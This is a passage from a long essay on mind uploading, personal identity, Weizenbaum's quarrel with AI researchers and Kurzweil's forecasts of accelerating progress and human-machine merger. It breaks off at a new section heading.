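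Penrose's alternative was that the brain uses quantum physics in a way that no ordinary computer can copy. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing Penrose's own book for The New York Review of Books, saw little to support it. Neurons add up many inputs before they fire, so a single quantum event should rarely make a difference. On present evidence, the first premise is more likely true than false, but it remains unclear whether the person who wakes up in the machine would be the original person.

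### Two Doreens

Suppose Doreen's scan leaves her unharmed, and the second Doreen wakes up in the next room. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans a traveller and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves the original with a failing heart and a few days to live. "When I pinch myself, he feels nothing," Parfit wrote, and it seems clear that the replica is someone else. In a later version (Parfit, 1987), the replica tells the dying man not to worry, because he will look after the man's children and finish his book.

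Moravec answered by comparing a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" is one message no matter how many books contain it, and it lasts until the final copy is gone. By this reasoning, two copies of Doreen are one person at the moment of copying, so destroying either one immediately kills nobody. If both live for a year, they become different people, and destroying one is murder.

On Moravec's view, if a technician came to dispose of the original Doreen after five minutes, she would lose five minutes of memories, which is less than people lose under a general anaesthetic. Doreen would presumably object. Moravec called this kind of reaction an "evolutionary hangover" and compared it to fear of flying. But accident figures show that flying is safe, and there could be no similar evidence that Doreen survives, because her copy would report a successful transfer whether or not she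 did.

The message comparison also leaves out feeling, which makes the case troubling. Unlike a burning book, the original Doreen would feel her destruction, and the copy next door wouldn't spare her that.

Parfit found a better defence than Moravec's. He agreed that the replica is a different person but denied that this matters. He argued that ordinary survival matters because someone in the future will have your memories, character and plans, connected in the right way to your present ones. A replica has all of that, so being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". This view avoids the absurdity of saying that two people in separate rooms are one person. But it is hard for the dying traveller to accept, because he must find the replica on Mars almost as comforting as a cure.

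### Does it help to go slowly?

Moravec's operation feels safer than a scanner because it never produces a second patient. Chalmers developed that intuition into an argument. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months, and Dave*ₙ* is the result after *n* months. If each Dave*ₙ₊₁* is the same person as Dave*ₙ*, then Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as Dave.

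The reasoning has the same form as the puzzle about the heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough of them does. Perhaps Dave likewise survives a little less each month. Chalmers replied that our brains constantly lose neurons and replace their matter, so if small changes kill people gradually, we may all be dying that way already.

Chalmers then argued that if uploading over 100 months is safe, it should also be safe over a few hours, a few seconds or an instant, and an instant upload is the destructive scan. But he also argued the other way. If a scan that leaves Dave unharmed produces a "DigiDave" who is plainly not Dave, it is hard to see how killing Dave would turn DigiDave into him. Both arguments are persuasive, but they can't both be right. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he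 would hesitate before a destructive scan.

Other philosophers are split too. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards saying that a person survives teleportation into new matter, and 31% towards saying that the person dies. The 2020 survey included a question about uploading itself, and just over half chose death while just over a quarter chose survival.

Kurzweil, who wants uploading to work, has admitted the problem more openly than Moravec did. If he were told that his copy was ready and his old body was no longer needed, Kurzweil wrote, "I may beg to differ." He accepted that he would not survive the destruction of the original. He also noted that gradual replacement has the same result, a new Ray and no old one, and in 2002 he left the dilemma unsolved. In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), he again concluded that the copy "is not you", but decided that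 gradual replacement preserves identity because it resembles the way the body continually replaces its own material.

A Mind Matters article (2025) finds the same position in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and argues against it. The slow and fast methods preserve exactly the same pattern, so if a person survives only the slow one, a person must be more than a pattern.

Kurzweil could accept this and say that survival requires both a pattern and an unbroken stream of consciousness. That view is sensible, but it rules out everything Moravec offered except the long operation with the button. Moravec described the instant scan as an option "for the squeamish", and he expected people to travel between planets as laser beams and restore themselves from tape after accidents. If continuity matters, you would no more survive through a backup tape than through a twin.

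### Hayles and the missing body

Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who had trained as a chemist, read Moravec's operation as a nightmare and wrote *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) partly to find out how an intelligent person could believe in it. She traced the belief to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon defined information in terms of probabilities, without reference to what a message means or what carries it. The definition was very useful for telephone lines. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, then applied it to people, and it became natural to think of a mind as information that happened to be in a body. Hayles objected that information always exists in some physical form, and that a form as particular as the human body shapes the mind in it.

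The best reply to the objection that information always needs a body is that Moravec's patient has one. The program runs on a physical computer and controls physical limbs. The objection doesn't establish that the body must be the original one. If hormones and gut signals affect how people think, a surgeon could simulate those too, and Chalmers's version of a perfect upload allows for parts of the brain other than neurons.

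In 1986 Moravec defined a person as the pattern "going on in my head and body", but the surgeon in his proposed operation copies only the head and discards the rest, so by his own definition part of the person is lost. The patient then gets a new body in the "style, color, and material of your choice". Moravec left himself especially open to Hayles's criticism when he asked whether a mind needs hardware at all. He suggested that a person written down in a book might feel just as real to themselves, then said he wasn't prepared to take the idea further.

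### Bringing back the dead

If a person is a pattern, death might be reversible for anyone whose pattern can be worked out. According to Penrose's review of *Mind Children*, Moravec expected future computers to recover every detail of the past by running the laws of physics backwards, much as astronomers can calculate where a planet was a thousand years ago. The computers could then simulate the people who lived in that past. He thought that "it might be fun" to resurrect everyone who had ever lived.

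This assumes that the present contains enough information to reconstruct the past, that a computer could collect it accurately enough, and that the resulting simulation would be the dead person. Penrose called the scheme "a total misconception" because nobody could know the physical state of the world remotely well enough, however powerful their computer.

He was right, as simple arithmetic shows. If each collision between air molecules makes an error in their calculated positions ten times bigger, an error the width of an atom grows to a metre after ten collisions, and a molecule in ordinary air has billions of collisions every second. Planets are predictable because they rarely collide with anything. Much of the evidence has also left the Earth as light, which no machine can catch.

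A more modest plan is to rebuild people from records. Chalmers thought a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from brain scans, videos, writings and the memories of friends. Kurzweil hopes to bring back his father this way. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has a similar plan for himself if he dies too early, in which robots would sort through his belongings and scan his frozen corpse.

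A person's records don't fully determine what their mind is like, though. Doreen's emails, prescriptions and holiday videos would fit thousands of slightly different women who all tell the same jokes but have different private thoughts. A computer could produce any of them, and although her friends might be delighted with the result, nobody could check whether it was right.

Someone would also have to want to reconstruct the person. Chalmers doubted that our successors would bother with everyone, and considered leaving money in a bank account to pay them. His own strategy was to write about uploading, hoping they would reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".

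### How far emulation has come

Brain emulation means running a simulation detailed enough to do what a particular brain does. Researchers have made real progress on small animals.

| Tissue | Neurons | What exists | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 136 of the animal's 302 | Simulated nerves and body (2024) | Zigzag crawling towards a target |
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 | Complete wiring map and a simplified simulation (2024) | Which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding, and part of the grooming circuit |
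| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 84,000 | Wiring map, with recordings from the living animal (2025) | Nothing, as a map doesn't run |
| Whole mouse cortex | Nearly 10 million | Supercomputer simulation (2025) | Electrical activity, but no behaviour |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | Wiring map (2024) | Nothing, as a map doesn't run |

The fruit fly is the most impressive case. The FlyWire consortium mapped its brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a model that predicted which neurons would make a fly feed. They confirmed many of the predictions in live flies. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed, although separate controllers produced the leg movements. The model represents every neuron as the same simple unit, leaves out most of the brain's chemistry and can't learn. It captures something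 about flies in general but nothing the mapped fly had learnt during its life, which is what a person would most want to keep.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same resolution would fill about 1.7 billion one-terabyte drives. Storage will get cheaper, and AI already does much of the tracing, so the brain's size isn't a permanent obstacle.

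The scanning method matters more to whether the person survives. Researchers make these maps by cutting dead tissue into very thin slices and photographing them. No existing instrument can read a living brain neuron by neuron while the patient talks and presses a button, as Moravec's surgeon does. So the technology is advancing towards the destructive scan, which Chalmers would hesitate to undergo and Kurzweil thinks he would not survive.

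### What Doreen gets if pattern identity is false

If a person is more than a pattern, Doreen dies in the scanner. If the upload is conscious, a new person wakes up with her memories and a very good life ahead. Her children would have someone who loves them and knows the family stories, which is worth something, as it was to Parfit's dying traveller. Doreen herself benefits only as she would from leaving a generous will. If the upload isn't conscious, her children have a convincing imitation of her, and there is no new person to enjoy the good life.

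An enthusiast might say that she should gamble anyway. At 52, she might expect another 35 years. If an upload could last 10,000 years, even a 1% chance that pattern identity is true gives her 100 years on average, nearly three times as many. But she can take the same gamble without giving up her 35 years by having the scan on her deathbed, when she has almost nothing to lose. Uploading is then a reasonable last resort even for someone who thinks it probably won't work, as long as her brain is still in good condition and she can afford it.

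Moravec, however, wanted to let people keep up with the machines. For that, Doreen would have to move her mind into a machine early, because she falls further behind as she waits. That puts pressure on healthy people to take the risk while they still have decades of life to lose.

Even if pattern identity is true, an uploaded person may not remain the same person for long. Moravec expected uploads to trade memories and skills until "you will remember mostly other people's experiences". In 1986 he had already concluded that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with copies of us, because competition would shape both into the same thing. He offered uploading as a way for people to take part in the future personally, but by his own account they would eventually lose their separate identities.

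## Joseph Weizenbaum's quarrel with his fellow AI researchers

Penrose and Hayles thought that Moravec had misunderstood the mind. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed, but he also believed that Moravec's ideas would do harm even if nobody ever built the robots. By the time *Mind Children* came out, he had been arguing with his colleagues for over a decade about what computers should do, a dispute that began with a program he had written.

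### ELIZA

Weizenbaum came from a Jewish family in Berlin and fled to the United States in 1936, when he was 13. According to Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, Weizenbaum designed a computer system for the Bank of America in 1955 and became a professor at MIT in 1963. Three years later he published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations.

ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. The program looked for a keyword in each sentence and applied a rule attached to it. For example, it could respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can say "tell me about boats" without seeming to know nothing about boats.

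*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, lists three reactions to his program ELIZA that shocked him. People wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested using programs like it for treatment, and some believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she used it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

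The therapists worried Weizenbaum more than the secretary did, because she had only enjoyed an illusion while they were proposing to hand over their own work to a program. If they thought a few keyword rules could do that work, he wondered what they believed they were doing when they sat with a patient.

### Calculation and judgment

Weizenbaum answered his colleagues in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Its subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, describes the change he feared. He worried that judgment, which means deciding what matters when no rule settles it, would give way to following explicit rules to a result.

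One example in Weizenbaum's book, described in the University of St Andrews lecture notes *Computer Power and Human Reason*, comes from the Vietnam War. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed scattering landmines widely as a technical alternative. They had judged the bombing to be wrong, then turned that judgment into a question about the most efficient way to fight. Weizenbaum called this habit the "imperialism of instrumental reason".

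Weizenbaum argued that human judgment comes from living a human life, with a body, a childhood and loved ones who can be lost. A computer that learned from the world would have very different experiences. He therefore set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, but thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatric clinic, but thought it should not be given the job because it would decide on grounds that no person should accept. He called it "obscene" to wire an animal's brain to a computer, or to put a computer in a role that requires respect, understanding and love.

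Weizenbaum's objection combines two arguments, and one can fail while the other holds. The first is that computers aren't yet good enough for certain tasks. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes a sentence from his book that begins, "Since we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", which is a reason to withhold those tasks only until computers improve. The second is that people owe each other some kinds of attention, however good the machine is. Suppose a program comforts a widow better than any counsellor available to her could. The first argument would no longer apply. According to the second, she would still be missing something, but Weizenbaum would have to explain what it is and why she shouldn't decide for herself whether she minds.

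### "An Unreasonable Book"

John McCarthy, who later recommended *Mind Children* for publication, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He found it moralistic and incoherent and attributed five main points to it. Weizenbaum answered a draft of the review in April 1976, and McCarthy replied two days later.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, and repeated that this intelligence would be alien. He had not claimed that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, then pointed to people who are both deaf and blind, yet develop a view of the world much like everyone else's. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that understanding requires a normal set of senses. But deaf-blind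 people have human bodies and usually grow up in families, and Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack both.

In a 1967 paper on ELIZA, Weizenbaum had argued that even people never understand one another completely. The point struck Akito (2019), in *論文:コンピュータによるコンテキストの理解*, a Japanese translation of the paper. It is a problem for Weizenbaum's own position, because if understanding is always partial, a computer's alienness is a matter of degree, and he never said how alien a computer must be before it should be ruled out for a task.

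Weizenbaum agreed that one of his main points was that there are tasks computers should not do. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that he feared computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as objects. McCarthy said he would rather deny that lobotomy cures anybody, because it destroys part of the personality. This brings the two men close together, since both thought a real cure must leave the person whole. They disagreed about whether a computer could provide one, but neither had any evidence, and McCarthy thought it was too early to build such a program.

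**Science has given people a wrong view of life, and it is not the main source of knowledge.** McCarthy listed these as two points, but the dispute over them was much the same. Weizenbaum said he objected to treating any one system of thought, scientific or religious, as the only legitimate one. He asked McCarthy how he knew that his children were his own. McCarthy admitted that he had overstated his case and instead called science the main reliable source of *general* knowledge, though he said he wasn't satisfied with that either. A DNA test can now establish paternity, but few people have ever relied on one.

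Weizenbaum said he knew of very few bad people and named Hitler and Himmler, but he thought the Department of Defense was bad on the whole. The department was funding research on speech recognition, which he expected large organisations to use for eavesdropping. McCarthy defended the department and offered to drop the subject if Weizenbaum would. Weizenbaum was right about the eavesdropping. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency was using speech recognition to search recorded calls.

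McCarthy had a stronger argument when he asked what "obscene" meant, and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He feared that officials would use so vague a word to decide which research could go ahead.

Weizenbaum gave his best answer 14 years later, in a lecture at Klagenfurt in Austria. In Weizenbaum (1990), *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage*, he said that nobody can name the exact moment when day becomes night, but everybody knows that midnight is night. His examples of equally clear cases were an atomic bomb the size of a fountain pen and a germ designed to kill people of one race. This answers half of McCarthy's complaint, because some cases can be clear even when the boundary is vague.

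The other half concerns who decides the unclear cases, and Weizenbaum's own record is discouraging. He said that the CT scanner, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image and lets doctors find a brain tumour without opening the skull, looked like sunshine when taken alone. But many pregnant Americans never saw a doctor, so he ranked the scanner at about priority 79 and said one could call it an instrument of the devil. He had a fair point about prenatal care, but a research council that followed his advice would have delayed a valuable machine that American hospitals now use for tens of millions of scans a year.

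Other readers were kinder than McCarthy. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, called the book a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". His Stanford colleague Buchanan (1976), in a review of the same title, thought computer scientists could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory praised McCarthy's review, but in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976) he also saw important concerns behind the "sometimes shrill accusations". McCarthy did not soften his criticism. His *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986) corrected the spelling of "intelligentsia" and referred readers back to his old review.

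### The comparison with *Mein Kampf*

Platt reported in 1995 that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum had already made much the same comparison in the title of the Klagenfurt lecture, which translates as "Artificial Intelligence as the Final Solution to the Human Question".

Weizenbaum told his audience that Moravec had merely published what AI researchers had been discussing for 25 years. He recalled a seminar he attended around 1970 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Someone asked whose side they would take in a conflict between human beings and the intelligence in the universe. Weizenbaum said he was the only person there who sided with humanity. He was relying on a twenty-year-old memory, but his account is believable because Minsky liked to say that God had been a mediocre engineer and that, with luck, the robots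 would keep people as pets.

Weizenbaum had read about 25 reviews of *Mind Children*, and he complained that every reviewer asked whether the plan would work. He thought it more important to ask why anyone would want it. He feared that if people got used to the idea that humanity was going to disappear anyway, even a nuclear war might not seem so bad.

He explained the Nazi comparison more fully to Pörksen, in a conversation first published in 2000. The Nazis had described Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them. Minsky had called the brain a "meat machine", and Weizenbaum pointed out that English uses "flesh" for what is alive and "meat" for what you can fry. He feared that such language destroyed respect for people and made their end seem bearable. Pörksen said he didn't see the purpose of the analogy. Weizenbaum answered that Moravec obviously didn't practise the Hitler salute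 in front of the mirror, but that a German Jew would naturally notice the resemblance.

The comparison is unfair to Moravec. The Nazis set out to kill particular living people, whereas Moravec wanted to give everybody a pension. The comparison also assumes that people who think of the brain as a machine will treat each other worse, which Weizenbaum didn't justify. Doctors have thought of the heart as a pump for centuries, and this has mostly benefited their patients.

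Believing that a person is information also doesn't imply that the person is dispensable. Weizenbaum observed that a Beethoven quartet on a compact disc is one very long number, and somebody could accept that and still be horrified to see the last copy destroyed. *Mind Children* treats people as dispensable because of a further claim, which Weizenbaum quoted, that very little will be lost when they vanish, since the machines will remember nearly everything about them. His moral charge against that claim is sound. Even if a record of Doreen's life were complete in every detail, she would still have lost the years she had left.

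Moravec told Platt that he didn't consider this a "demise" at all, because the robots would be a continuation of us.

### Minsky's case for escaping human limits

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, took up Moravec's idea of machines as children and gave it a more attractive argument. He started with what is wrong with human beings. Medicine had greatly increased the average lifespan, but hardly anyone lived past about 115. Our minds are limited too. In experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate, 12 hours of learning a day for 100 years comes to

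2 × 43,200 × 365 × 100 ≈ 3 billion bits,

which would fit on one compact disc. Memorising the complete works of Shakespeare would take at least four years.

Minsky expected people to escape these limits a piece at a time. Surgeons already replaced worn-out organs, and he expected them to go on to connect devices to the brain, perhaps through the thick bundle of nerves that joins its two halves, and eventually to replace every part. People would then have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He thought we could also build "mind-children" that thought a million times faster than we do. He ended by answering the question in his title, "Yes, but they will be our children."

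The first half of this is persuasive. Few people would refuse a treatment that prevented dementia, and Weizenbaum never explained how much of a body one could replace before losing something important. But the essay moves too quickly from improving people to building their successors. Doreen would benefit from a better memory, but she may get nothing from a laboratory building a mind that thinks a million times faster than hers, even if it is called her child. Minsky asked how many of these minds there should be and who should decide what they are like, but he didn't answer.

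Minsky was also quick to dismiss people who disagreed. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They asked whether they would be bored and what would happen if they outlived their friends. Minsky thought they secretly feared that they didn't deserve to live so long, and he wondered whether people so resigned to death might be dangerous. He didn't analyze his scientist friends this way when they said they wanted centuries more for their research. Worrying about outliving your friends is a good reason not to want to live for 500 years, and it isn't evidence of low self-esteem.

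Minsky's last argument was that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that our job is to make sure their work doesn't end in "meaningless waste". But those creatures weren't working towards anything. An octopus that starved after laying its eggs didn't want superintelligent descendants, so no one can let it down by failing to build them. Weizenbaum could have given the same reply to the colleagues who told him that evolution's goal was to perfect intelligence.

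### Which of his claims survive in 2026

Weizenbaum told his Klagenfurt audience that a computer could not, even in principle, take over human experience. He gave the example of a hand on the shoulder, which means one thing from a lover and another from a policeman, and argued that you must have a shoulder to understand this. He also argued that people know a great deal that they can't put into words, so no string of bits could capture a person.

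These claims depended on what machines couldn't do, and they have weakened badly. In his conversation with Pörksen, Weizenbaum imagined a hand touching the shoulder of a young man in a library who has just quarrelled with his girlfriend, and then the shoulder of a wanted criminal in a station waiting room. Any current chatbot can explain how the meaning of the touch differs, despite having no body. Unspoken knowledge is less of an obstacle than he thought, because modern AI systems learn from examples without anyone having to state the rules. A chatbot may still not understand the touch as a person does, but that is a claim about inner experience, and it gives much less reason to expect the machine to make bad decisions.

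The same change affects his warning about ELIZA. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik* includes a chapter on the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to attribute human qualities to a program, as one of its myths of AI. ELIZA's users were wrong about almost everything they attributed to it. People who think a current chatbot follows their story are mostly right, though they may still be wrong to think it cares about them.

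Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy has held up only in part. *What I'm Reading This Week* (Sandvig, 2015) treated it as part of a debate that had passed, but the debate has returned. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, people with depression or anxiety who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and staff supervised the chatbot's messages. Still, the result counts against Weizenbaum, who wrote that he could not see how such a system could cure people in any reasonable sense. The trial measured symptoms, so it doesn't settle whether patients come to see themselves as objects.

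Weizenbaum's lack of interest in feasibility is the weakest part of his position today. He told Pörksen that nobody needed to fear the robots, which would arrive only in the distant future if at all, and that debating the technology was "a losing game". He could limit his worry to the idea because he was confident the machines were far away. If they are close, people need to know what they will be able to do and when, as well as what their designers think of humanity. Some of his other concerns, however, become more pressing as machines improve.

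Responsibility is one of them. In a 1972 passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that "no human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'", which leaves nobody to argue with. Suppose the office that pays Doreen's pension in Moravec's robot economy cuts it in half, and the clerk tells her the system decided. She has a good chance of getting the decision overturned if the system is usually wrong, but if it is right 99 times out of 100, the clerk will probably assume she is mistaken, even if the system got her case wrong. A right of appeal to a person would help if that person had the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the machine.

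Weizenbaum believed that people have dignity whatever machines can or can't do. Pörksen suggested that the failures of AI might restore people's confidence by showing them what only they can do. Weizenbaum called that nonsense because it still measured people against machines. Moravec thought that people should bow out once they could no longer contribute, but Weizenbaum believed that nobody had to earn their place by being useful. He also warned against judging human worth by how well a computer plays chess. Any such judgment would have needed revising in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

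## Kurzweil's forecast of a merger between people and machines

Kurzweil has been measuring people against machines since the 1980s, which Weizenbaum refused to do. He agrees with Moravec that unaided human brains will lose to machines, but he predicts that people will merge with them rather than retire or give way. He told Science Friday that this would be like using a phone, except that the answer would appear in your head without any typing.

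### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil dates the merger with an argument about the speed of progress, which Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out as a small mathematical model. It starts from the fact that engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The simplest version has two equations:

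V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computers better in proportion to what people know. The second makes knowledge grow faster in proportion to how good the computers are. Together they make knowledge grow at a rate proportional to the amount that already exists, which is exponential growth, like compound interest:

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil's data suggested something faster still. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by about 2000. To explain the shrinking doubling time he added N, the money spent on computing, which also grows exponentially:

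N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The exponent now grows exponentially too, so Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. The formula printed in the 2001 essay doesn't grow this way, because its exponent simplifies to a multiple of t². *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave a proper derivation.

The crucial assumption, which produces steady exponential growth, is that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which people learn to build better computers. If it instead takes four times the computing power to learn twice as fast, then without rising investment knowledge grows roughly as t², which is slower than exponential. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix shows that if the rate of learning grows with the square of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date.

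We can't tell from the historical trend which case is true, because rising investment can hide diminishing returns. If spending grows exponentially, computers can improve exponentially even when each improvement is harder to find than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The industry kept the trend going by spending more and more on research. The trend could continue if AI systems do the work of the extra researchers.

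### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He wrote in 2001 that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the world would see a century of progress, at the 2000 rate, in only 25 years. The sum that produces his figure is

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years.

This credits every year with the speed that progress reaches only at the end of its decade. If the speed rises smoothly, the total is

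∫₀²⁵ 2^(t/10) dt ≈ 67 years,

and a full century of progress takes about 30 years. The same shortcut turns roughly 15,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century into the 20,000 that he advertised in the essay and again in a talk to the Long Now Foundation (2005).

Those errors matter far less than the assumption in the first step that "progress" is a quantity whose rate doubles every ten years. Computer speed can be measured in standard units, but nobody knows how many years of progress penicillin represents, or whether the web represents more.

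Another of Kurzweil's rules cannot hold indefinitely. In *Appendix L*, Bess describes it as a doubling that takes 14 years, then another that takes seven, and so on. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time (14 + 7 + 3.5 + …) never exceeds 28 years, so the rule, taken literally, implies an infinite number of doublings before about 2028. Kurzweil doesn't believe this and says that growth will stay finite, so the halving must stop at some point, but the rule doesn't specify when.

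Kurzweil's own later figures show that the growth rate of computing power per dollar has already stopped rising. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had 18 years earlier, in 2005, which is a doubling every sixteen months. Yearly doubling would have given a factor of 262,000, though the shortfall amounts to only about six years of progress. The book's main graph is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth is still very fast but is exponential rather than double exponential.

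### The dates

| Book | Human-level AI | People and machines |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Passes the Turing test by 2029 | No clear distinction between people and computers by 2099 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Passes the Turing test by 2029 | The singularity, with the merger at its centre, in 2045 |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | Better than all humans at every human skill by 2029 | Brains connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and the singularity follows by 2045 |

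Kurzweil has kept 2029 as the date of his forecast for a quarter of a century, which few forecasters do, but he now predicts more for that year. He originally predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a hidden machine and hidden people, and the machine passes if the judges can't tell which is which. He now predicts that a machine will outperform everyone at everything. The increase in intelligence he expects from the merger has shrunk. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him promising a billionfold increase by 2045, whereas his 2024 book promises "many millions-fold".

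Kurzweil's plan for joining brains to computers relies on nanobots, robots no bigger than a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, settle beside neurons and communicate by radio. They could replace signals from the eyes and skin with signals from a virtual world, or link the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in a data centre. In 2001 he expected the technology by around 2030. The plan at least begins without the copying problem that troubled him about uploads, because the original brain stays in place.

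### Marking the predictions

Kurzweil's authority depends heavily on his record, which he scores himself. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he first counted 108 predictions from his 1999 book and rated 102 entirely or essentially correct by the end of 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he raised the count to 147. According to *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86% he often quotes. He told Fortune (2017) that 78% had come true exactly to the year, and named self-driving cars as one of his misses.

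Other people have judged Kurzweil's predictions much more harshly. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong asked two separate groups of volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false. Another 34 volunteers later judged 105 statements about life in 2019 from Kurzweil's 1999 book.

| Judges | Year predicted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
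| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

The remaining predictions were partly right or impossible to decide. Part of the gap comes from how people read and divide the predictions, as a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out. For instance, Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 computers would be "largely invisible" and embedded in walls, chairs, clothing and bodies. A generous judge might mark this correct because of smart watches and pacemakers, while a strict one might mark it wrong because people still use laptops.

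Getting 42% of such specific forecasts roughly right after ten years is better than most people would do, but it is about half the accuracy he claims, and the score fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. The prediction that the judges found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The only five predictions for 2019 that every judge called false were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that feels real. These technologies only have to fool the senses from outside the skull, which should be much easier than merging people with machines.

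### Will faster progress make life better?

Kurzweil argues that technology has made life better and is accelerating, so life will get better faster. He has good evidence for the first claim. A Cato Institute review of his 2024 book repeats his figures that the share of people in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018 and that 87% of the world can read. He told an audience at AI for Good that incomes are rising around the world "but people don't feel that way". He is right that people tend to underrate these gains.

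But all this happened while the economy needed people. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew throughout the nineteenth century and peaked at about 26 million around 1915. Extrapolating from that growth would have suggested that the number would keep rising, but by 1960, after tractors and lorries came into use, only about three million were left.

Kurzweil answers that people, unlike horses, can merge with the machines. His 2024 book predicts that "rather than AI being a competitor, it will become an extension of ourselves". So his case for human welfare depends much more on the merger than on the graphs of poverty and literacy.

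It isn't clear that merging would save Doreen's job. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a merged mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part during the 2030s, and millions of times by 2045. Even in the 2030s, a pharmacy could use the artificial part without Doreen and lose about a thousandth of the ability. Something similar has happened in chess, where a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years after Deep Blue. Chess programs are now so strong that the person mostly adds mistakes.

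The 2001 essay says that the new intelligence should still count as human because it descends from human civilisation. Moravec said much the same of his robots, but this doesn't help anyone who can't pay the rent. A better defence of the merger is that it isn't meant to keep people in work. A merged Doreen could follow the machines' discoveries and enjoy them without the baby talk that Moravec worried about, though she would need some other source of income.

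### People who refuse, cannot pay or lose their jobs first

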